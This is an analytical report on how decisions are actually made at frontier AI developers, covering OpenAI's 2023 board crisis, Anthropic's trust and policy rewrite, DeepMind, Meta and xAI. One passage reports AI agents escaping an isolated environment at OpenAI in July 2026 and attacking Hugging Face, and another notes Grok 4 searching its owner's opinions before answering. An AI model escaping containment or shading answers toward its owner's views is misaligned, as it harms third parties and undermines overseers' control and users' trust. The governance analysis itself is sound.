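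The right to halt a release is of little use to people who learn about the danger too late. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees depend on managers for most of what they know, and managers also decide when a model is ready to launch.

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic reduced this dependence. According to Anthropic, the changes required the company to brief the trust regularly and let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The trustees may have received briefings before, but now they can insist on them. They can also get a second opinion from people who don't work for the chief executive, which is especially useful to trustees who aren't AI safety specialists.

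The change did less to address timing. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the trustees saw the report. In ordinary cases the trustees see it only after the two executives have made their decision, so customers might have been using the model for more than a month when the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, but it doesn't yet require this.

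A body whose approval is required is in a stronger position because it can withhold approval until it gets the facts, like the wary board in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. OpenAI's committee is closer to this position than Anthropic's trustees usually are, since it has delayed some models just by asking for more information.

### Who can rewrite the rule

Executives who must follow a safety framework often help to write it. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and is responsible for updating the framework that governs them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director, so he can presumably vote on his own proposals.

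Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026 is the clearest example of how much such a change can matter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

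The 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risks, but Anthropic hasn't yet matched their protections. It can still pause in other cases, but it hasn't promised to.

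Anthropic says it made the change because, if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic made the change before it had faced such a situation. But the original promise bound Anthropic's executives only until the company replaced it. If the board approved the new version under the procedure now in force, it did so seven weeks before the trust's appointees first held a majority.

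OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also take competitors' weaker protections into account. OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind can count weak protections on a competitor's model as evidence that its own release would add little risk. Neither clause requires a separate vote by the board or an outside body, whereas Anthropic requires both its board and its trust to approve when this kind of argument is central.

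### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance practices that ensure they follow the framework. Violations can lead to civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. But the act doesn't require a developer to name the person or office that makes the final decision.

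Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the organization. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the code by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has a section on defining these responsibilities. The public may not see the full definitions, however. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is only the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the code. It assigns oversight of severe risks in the EU to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, but refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment.

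Some companies now describe these roles more clearly. An earlier Meta framework referred to "senior decision-makers", while the 2026 version assigns decisions to two specific offices. Meta made that change after California passed its law, though the timing doesn't prove the law caused it. Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, but it is only one paragraph long and names no office. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it "thin".

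xAI's governance section is even less informative. It has two sentences, and apart from the names they are almost identical to two that OpenAI had published a month earlier. Both companies refer to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", for example. OpenAI has an advisory group and a committee that can halt a release, and xAI has described neither, so wording that suits both companies can't reveal much about how either one makes decisions.

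The laws require little, partly because they follow what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, found that US states had passed modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding proposals had failed. Publication has been more useful for tracking changes to companies' own rules. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its reasons for them, within 30 days, and Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see when a company weakens a promise, even if they can't see who argued against it.

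## How decisions were really taken at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, then reinstated him four days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. This is the clearest known example at a frontier developer of the difference between formal authority and de facto control, and testimony and private messages have since revealed much of what the people involved wanted. At Anthropic, no dispute between trustees and managers has become public, so its record supports much weaker conclusions.

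Most of the new evidence about OpenAI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman and Microsoft. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). It did not rule on their merits, so no court has decided whose account of 2023 is right. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the lawsuit's documents and warns that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

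### How the board got a majority

In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's six directors could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The six were Altman himself, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever wanted to remove Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, according to his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He said it hadn't been feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

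Four directors were able to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 because three others had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The departures cut the board from nine members to six, which made four votes a majority. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that the remaining directors couldn't agree on any replacements.

At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

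The outside directors already felt poorly informed. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, GeekWire reports. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. The directors were supposed to judge Altman, but he was also their main source of information about the company. McCauley testified that they doubted they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

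### November 17 to 21, 2023

On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the four directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to be interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, ten to fifteen minutes before the board told Altman. The directors had voted 4–0 to dismiss him, and they also removed Brockman from the board. In their public statement, they said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

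Brockman and several researchers had resigned by that night, and many other employees had told him and Altman they would follow. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

On Saturday Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., in a few hours so that it could employ Altman and anyone who left with him. Over the same weekend OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it, and Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited. Sutskever opposed the merger, but the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

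On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

By Monday most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, with counts ranging from 738 to more than 750. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever now said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2023). The same day, Nadella publicly called for changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

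On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible new directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their links to competitors. Neither joined the board. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined four months later. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the economist Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers became a director anyway. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored all his suggestions.

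Altman returned that night as chief executive, without a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Bret Taylor joined him. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer. By holding out, the directors kept D'Angelo's seat, got a say in choosing the new members, and secured an independent investigation. Microsoft later got an observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

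### What the review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners, or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company.

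The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the review didn't explain what caused that breakdown. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

The finding about safety is hard to reconcile with some of the testimony. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo contained a version of this charge, but he admitted under oath that he had heard it from Murati and didn't know whether the review had taken place. The finding and the testimony may conflict less than they seem to, because if directors can't rely on what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews, their lack of trust is also a safety problem.

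### Why the dismissal failed

The board had the power to dismiss Altman, and nobody could overrule it. The dismissal took effect immediately, the board appointed two interim chief executives, and Altman returned only because the directors voted to rehire him. Microsoft had a contractual veto over some of OpenAI's "Major Decisions", dating from its 2019 investment. GeekWire's list of these decisions includes changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not the choice of chief executive, and Microsoft responded to the dismissal by offering jobs.

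Altman once said that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". When his lawyer returned to the remark in court, Altman pointed out that the board had fired him, rehired him and then appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

Another explanation is that the board used its power badly. The many avoidable mistakes it made support this. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo suggested people to interview, but he never spoke to several of the witnesses it named and recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Nadella said he never got a specific reason for it and called the board's handling of it "amateur city".

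But poor communication wasn't the whole problem, because even people who knew the board's reasons didn't stand by it. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who had compiled it, both signed the letter. The directors had also kept their plans secret partly because they feared that a slower inquiry would give Altman time to stop it.

The third explanation is that the power was too damaging to use, because employees had equity at stake and an outside employer to go to. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The buyers hadn't yet paid, and Fortune judged that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. According to Siegler, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's stake. That is more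 than $30 million per employee on average. Because Microsoft was preparing to cover it, employees could threaten to resign without risking much.

If this explanation is right, directors would have given way once mass departures became credible, whatever they still thought of Altman. Sutskever's testimony is consistent with that. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that he said he supported the reinstatement because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and that he called it "a Hail Mary". He also said he hadn't been worried about losing his own equity.

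Employees were already pledging to resign on Friday night, before Microsoft had prepared its subsidiary, so the job offer can't have started the revolt, though it probably helped it spread to almost everyone. The timing doesn't show whether employees acted out of loyalty or for money, because the share sale was at stake from the moment Altman lost his job. Many may have signed for both reasons, or because their colleagues had.

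How much the directors stood to lose by keeping Altman out also depended on what they valued. When executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that this would be consistent with its mission. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could have outvoted him and kept Altman out. They would have been left with a nonprofit that had few employees, and a partner preparing to hire those who left.

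The threat of losing the staff best explains why the board reversed itself, and the board's mistakes help explain why that threat grew so fast. No one can know whether a better-prepared dismissal would have lasted. If the directors had conducted interviews, found a committed successor and published their reasons, they might have kept enough of the staff to hold out.

Microsoft made the revolt much more credible, but it was also protecting itself from the consequences and had less freedom than its role suggests. It had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and depended on OpenAI's technology, as GeekWire reported from the trial. Nadella testified that hiring Altman's team was not his preferred outcome, but that their joining a competitor would have been the worst.

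### The limits of employee leverage

In 2023 OpenAI's employees had a popular leader, a single demand, shares that would lose value if that leader stayed away, and a rich company ready to hire them all. They are unlikely to have all four in a dispute about safety. Delaying one model, for example, wouldn't threaten everyone's equity, and staff might even side with the managers who wanted to release it.

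OpenAI's safety teams had no comparable leverage. The company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under control, after Sutskever left in May 2024. At the end of that year Rosie Campbell learned that OpenAI was also dissolving her team, AGI Readiness. She testified that members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. Employees made no mass threat to resign over the closures, though nearly the same workforce had used one to restore the chief executive.

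### The 2025 reversal

In May 2025, OpenAI's managers had to give up their December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. Taylor, the board's chair, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Musk was pushing in the same direction through a lawsuit. So were nonprofit leaders, labor advocates and foundations, whose campaign grew to more than 60 organizations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). But the attorneys general could go to court themselves, and the campaigners' main way to change the plan was through them.

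Microsoft could have stopped the conversion too, because it had the right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure. A Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, confirmed this in a deposition, though he also said the company had "zero voting rights". Microsoft used its position to bargain over its stake and its access to technology. It signed preliminary terms in September, four months after OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control, so those terms can't have caused that reversal.

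In 2023 every extra day of delay hurt OpenAI's board, because employees were preparing to leave. In 2025 delay hurt the managers instead, because a large funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. A lawsuit by an attorney general could have cost OpenAI that money even if the company eventually won.

The attorneys general changed the plan without a court ruling, and they didn't face the pressure that had defeated the directors. OpenAI's staff couldn't sway them by resigning, and its managers had no say in who held their offices. Still, the officials didn't get everything, since the profit caps disappeared and the two boards largely overlap. The episode is good evidence that outside legal authority can make OpenAI give up a plan its leaders wanted, but not that the nonprofit can do so by itself.

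### After the July 2026 security incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly isolated environment escaped, coordinated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure, and the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee could respond to it with the new powers that the attorneys general had obtained for them.

The directors' visible response was small. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Its agreements with the attorneys general required it to fill such a position by late October anyway, though the incident may have influenced whom it chose. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the timing looked more like public relations than active governance, but offers no evidence of their motives.

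The company took the other public steps. It disclosed several more safety incidents in September and set up a process for reporting them. It also wrote to California's governor in support of stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. Neither the Foundation's board nor the committee has publicly taken credit for these steps, published its own findings about the incident, or announced that it ordered any changes. California's attorney general had opened an investigation by early September, and the state sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

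The directors' silence could mean three things:

- **Consent.** They may have examined the managers' response and found it good enough. Minutes showing that they considered alternatives, or an outside expert's report, would support this reading.
- **Weakness.** They may have lacked the staff, information or will to act. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the incident. Nadella testified that he wasn't aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.
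- **Private influence.** They may have forced changes without announcing them. The committee has done this before, since its requests to delay models became widely known only when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about them.

Kolter's testimony makes it unsafe to assume that nothing happened. But his testimony concerned models awaiting release, and the July agents caused harm before any release. The committee's clearest power is to halt a launch, so it may have been poorly placed to prevent the incident, however determined its members were. It could still have demanded new controls on internal testing afterwards, and Christiano's arrival gave it another member able to judge them. The lawsuit may eventually reveal whether the committee demanded such controls, but its control over internal safety has not yet been publicly tested.

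### Anthropic's record

Four kinds of decision at Anthropic could have brought the mission, the investors' financial interests and the founders into conflict, but there is little public evidence of who made them. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, which makes it hard to judge how well they do it.

**Trust appointments.** By early October 2026 the trust had still not filled the board seat that Jay Kreps left in May. It isn't publicly known whether the trustees were slow, candidates turned them down, or they were waiting for someone else's approval. The vacancy left the trust's appointees without a majority on Anthropic's board while the company was preparing the most important change to its ownership since its founding. Vacancies had also shifted the majority on OpenAI's board in 2023, giving it to Altman's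 opponents.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause if it couldn't make its next models safe enough. There is no public account of how individual directors voted or what the trustees advised. The trustees couldn't have vetoed the change, so their silence is only weak evidence that they supported it. They could have criticized it publicly, or privately told their directors that it would affect reappointment. Nobody outside knows whether they gave that private warning.

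**Limited releases.** In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. This put caution ahead of immediate sales, but there is no sign that the two executives who normally decide on releases wanted a wider one. The decision is therefore some evidence of management's priorities, but it doesn't show whether the trust could restrain managers who were less cautious than the trustees.

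**The founder share.** The adoption of the founders' voting share in 2026 is the most informative of the four. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate the co-founders from outside shareholder pressure. Its later article, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, cited people familiar with the planning who said that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the change. The change favored the founders and required investors to give up most of their say in general votes.

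Judging by the votes it needed, the trust's own directors seem to have gone along with the charter amendment. Delaware law requires the board to approve such an amendment before shareholders vote. When Anthropic sought approval, the board apparently had six members, three of them chosen by the trust. If all six voted, the trust's three directors could have defeated the amendment by voting together against it, since Dario Amodei stood to benefit and so presumably could not have broken a tie. If both Amodeis stayed out of the vote, the amendment would have needed three of the remaining four directors, including at least two chosen by the trust.

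So unless the board's membership or its voting rules changed first, at least one director chosen by the trust probably voted to give the founders their majority. That isn't necessarily a defeat for the trust. The trustees may have thought founders committed to the mission were safer than investors who could outvote everyone. They could also have bargained for the terms of the new charter, which kept the trust's four seats. Or they may have felt unable to obstruct a public offering worth tens of billions of dollars. The vote count isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

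As far as is known, Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed a management decision. Even the company's dispute with the Pentagon did not set them against management. The lack of public opposition over three years could reflect good appointments and shared goals, or it could equally be because the trustees rarely learn of decisions early enough to contest them.

US securities rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns because of a disagreement with it that its executives know about. Anthropic had no such duty when Kreps left in May. If a director chosen by the trust quits over a safety dispute from now on, the public should hear about it within days, but it would still not hear about a dispute if the director lost the argument and stayed.

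### Who decided, and how good the evidence is

| Decision | Formal holder | Actual decider | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's nonprofit board, or managers acting for it | Altman and his managers | Strong on who decided; no open disagreement |
| Dismiss Altman, November 17, 2023 | Nonprofit board | Four of its six directors | Strong |
| Rehire Altman, November 21, 2023 | Nonprofit board | The board, under pressure from staff and Microsoft | Strong on the pressure; moderate on which part mattered most |
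| Choose OpenAI's new directors, November 2023 | Outgoing board | Altman and the outgoing directors, with Microsoft's advice | Moderate |
| Keep nonprofit control, May 2025 | Nonprofit board | The board, after pressure from two attorneys general | Moderate to strong |
| Respond to the July 2026 incident | OpenAI's managers, with oversight by the Foundation and its committee | Managers, as far as is visible | Weak; silence could mean consent, weakness or private influence |
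| Fill Anthropic's empty trust seat, May to October 2026 | Trustees | Unknown | Weak; the delay has several innocent explanations |
| Rewrite Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Probably the chief executive and the board | Weak; the trustees' advice is private |
| Limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably the same two people | Weak; no known disagreement |
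| Adopt the founder share, 2026 | Anthropic's board and shareholders | Founders, probably with support from directors the trust chose | Moderate, by inference from the vote count; silence could mean consent, weakness or a private bargain |

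## How decisions are really taken inside Google, Meta and SpaceX

Founders hold most of the votes at all three companies, but they use them differently. Google's founders leave most decisions about AI to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, though one of them, Sergey Brin, influences where the laboratory's people and chips go. Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI division himself in 2025, and Elon Musk has demanded changes to individual answers from xAI's chatbot, Grok. No director is publicly known to have stopped any of these founders.

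### DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted to build artificial general intelligence. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that he had announced this goal at a conference in August 2010. DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

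DeepMind's managers had no formal way to insist, because Alphabet owned the company and they could only resign. In practice, Hassabis had a good deal of freedom. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that he worked against some projects that might have earned Alphabet money or helped it compete in AI, though his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Around 2019 he reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to create a joint venture. He controlled much of DeepMind's research in practice but had no right to that control, so Google could take it back without changing a charter or breaking a contract.

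In April 2023, as Google tried to catch up with ChatGPT, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group. He put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit and promised it "the computational resources of Google" (Alba and Love, 2023). The merger gave Hassabis more researchers and chips, but it also gave Google much more reason to intervene, because his laboratory was now responsible for Gemini, the family of models on which Google's products would depend.

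### Who decides on Gemini

Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, two people told Cai. One deputy was Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. In 2025 Pichai also named him chief AI architect for all of Google, and he reported to Pichai in that job and to Hassabis in his old one, according to Reuters. He also moved from London to California. The man who ran Gemini now reported directly to Pichai, and some other DeepMind leaders lost influence over the project.

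On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, but nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. Google's safety framework doesn't specify who approves a release, so the spokesperson's statement is the clearest public indication of who decides whether a Gemini model is ready, though Pichai can still overrule Kavukcuoglu.

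*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes two readings of why Hassabis stepped back. In the messages published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis both presented the move as a way for Hassabis to concentrate on science and the long-term future of AI. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said it shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Google denied this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

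The change in reporting lines supports the engineers' account, whatever Hassabis's own reasons were. DeepMind also lost several nontechnical teams to Google's corporate departments. But the August change was smaller than the headlines suggested, because Google mostly gave a formal title to Kavukcuoglu, who was already doing the job. Five people told Cai that he had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and Hassabis wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

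Alphabet's board has played no visible part in these decisions. Alphabet's share price fell 4% the day Pichai announced the August changes, but no director publicly objected. The board could dismiss Pichai or order him to hold back a model, but its power over Gemini is untested.

### Brin's influence and the contest for chips

Brin no longer holds an executive title and can't formally give orders to anyone at DeepMind, but he still gets things done. When he wanted chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved, he messaged Kavukcuoglu, according to The Information's 2025 article *How Google’s New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere*. At a town hall in April 2026, he urged hundreds of employees to move faster. One person told Cai that Brin had also used his implicit power as co-founder to push resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves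 without human help.

Voting power can't fully explain Brin's influence. Larry Page has slightly more votes, yet staff describe no comparable influence from him. Page may just be less visible, since Hassabis discussed working with both founders in an interview described in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Brin's advantage seems to come from being there in person. One engineer told Nolan he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area, but described Brin as "incredibly hands-on".

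Accounts differ on how far Brin directs Gemini. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarizes a report, based on a dozen sources, that the August changes cemented his returning influence. The changes fit his known preferences. In early 2025 he had told Gemini staff to work in the same place and keep reporting lines across countries to a minimum, and he reportedly backed Kavukcuoglu. Brin himself said in June 2026 that people had "a little bit exaggerated" what his presence did for Gemini, according to the transcript *Sergey Brin* (2026).

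No dispute between Brin and Pichai is publicly known, though one would reveal more about how Google makes decisions. Both wanted Google to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and planned to release it in June, but missed that date and another in July. The model lagged behind competitors at coding in internal tests. Brin's call for speed didn't get it released sooner, though he may not have wanted to release a weak model either.

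Pichai's authority is easiest to see in how Google allocates computing power. Google's search business, its cloud business and DeepMind all want the company's TPUs. The retired AI professor Oren Etzioni said that "every TPU has three suitors" in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Google describes its allocation process as "rigorous" and "ongoing". Pichai oversees all three groups, so he can settle disputes they can't resolve themselves.

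DeepMind doesn't always get the resources it wants. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that Google's cloud business grew by 82% in a quarter, partly by renting out chips that Google's own researchers said they couldn't get. The cloud business's customers include Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Two people told Cai that the chip shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for coding. Senior managers in the cloud business expected to get along better with Kavukcuoglu, who had already been their main contact at DeepMind.

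### Google's military work

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

Google kept the contract even though more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of arguing against the contract internally. He had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly gave the contract as their reason for leaving.

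Nolan doesn't say who approved the deal, but the letter's signers evidently believed that Pichai could cancel it. The episode shows that DeepMind's researchers had no veto over military uses of the models they built, even with the support of well-known scientists. If DeepMind had gained the independence its managers wanted in 2021, it might have been able to refuse the deal.

### Zuckerberg's rebuilding of Meta's AI division

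Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Within three months Zuckerberg had created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it as Chief AI Officer. Wang had run Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in the deal that brought him over. Zuckerberg approached many of the other recruits himself and reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million.

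The people who had run Meta's AI work lost their influence quickly. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, now reported to Wang. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the new group developing its most advanced models. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. He later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole organization behind it. LeCun was hardly neutral, since he had lost influence in the reorganization, but the job cuts and new reporting lines are consistent with his account.

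New recruits left too, and at least two returned to OpenAI within weeks. Neither their departures nor LeCun's changed Zuckerberg's plan.

Zuckerberg also reversed Meta's best-known AI policy. In a July 2024 essay he argued that publishing model weights was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the new division released its first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Zuckerberg announced the change, but it's less clear whose idea it was. Wang's team had reportedly discussed a closed model in the summer of 2025. If Zuckerberg simply accepted their proposal, Wang had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even though he couldn't overrule Zuckerberg.

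Better evidence of how Zuckerberg handles disagreement comes from internal Meta messages that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against the company and that became public in January 2026. Safety staff had warned in 2024 that minors might have sexual conversations with Meta's AI companions. One employee wrote that they had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. Meta said that the state had selected the messages misleadingly, and other messages show that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Even so, Zuckerberg reportedly disagreed with employees about the parental controls and got his way.

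Outsiders have had more success. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, after months of criticism from politicians and shortly before the New Mexico case went to trial. Investors have also influenced Zuckerberg without outvoting him. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, when he was spending heavily on virtual reality, and that November he cut 11,000 jobs. But after the shares fell 11% in a day in October 2025 over the cost of AI, he increased spending. A falling share price makes it harder to pay and keep staff, so it can influence a founder whom shareholders can't remove, but the fall evidently has to be large and lasting.

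### Musk's direction of xAI and Grok

Musk intervenes in finer detail than Zuckerberg is known to. In June 2025 he called one of Grok's answers to a user a "major fail" and said he was working on it. The answer was that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. In July he apologized for another answer, that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization, and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times found that in the next version of Grok the answer was low birth rates, a favorite concern of Musk's.

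Some of these changes went badly wrong. In early July xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologized, blamed a faulty update and deleted the instruction. Musk had publicly demanded a less "politically correct" Grok, but nobody has shown that he wrote or approved the instruction.

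A founder's known opinions can affect a product without a direct instruction, so a strange answer from Grok isn't necessarily evidence of an order from Musk. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said an employee it didn't name had changed Grok's instructions without authorization and bypassed its review process. Only xAI knows who made the change and why. Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said nobody had told it to do this and that the model had inferred it should match the company's views.

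Musk has also kept control while losing nearly all his xAI co-founders. Eleven people founded the company with him in 2023. Six of them had left or announced their departure by around the time SpaceX acquired xAI in early February 2026. Musk said that reorganizing the company had meant parting with some people. In March he wrote that xAI hadn't been built right the first time and was being rebuilt, and by the end of that month all eleven had reportedly gone. Their reasons varied, and one left because of illness. None of the departures is known to have made him give up a decision.

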